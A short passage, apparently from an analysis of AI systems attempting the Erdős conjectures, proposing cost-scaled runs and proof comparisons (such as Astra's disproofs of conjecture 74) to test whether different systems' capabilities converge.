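The Erdős conjectures would be a good way to test whether capabilities converge as computing grows. Adamczewski and Bloom would like to see more work on how the number of solutions grows with spending. At $3,000 per conjecture, one attempt at all 68 would cost up to $204,000 per system, about as much as Epoch spent on Astra in total. If the exchange rate between two systems fell as they solved more conjectures, that would be direct evidence of convergence.

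It would also be useful to compare the systems' proofs. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 contain three distinct arguments. If a very different system independently produced the same three, chance would be a much less plausible explanation for its similarity to Astra.
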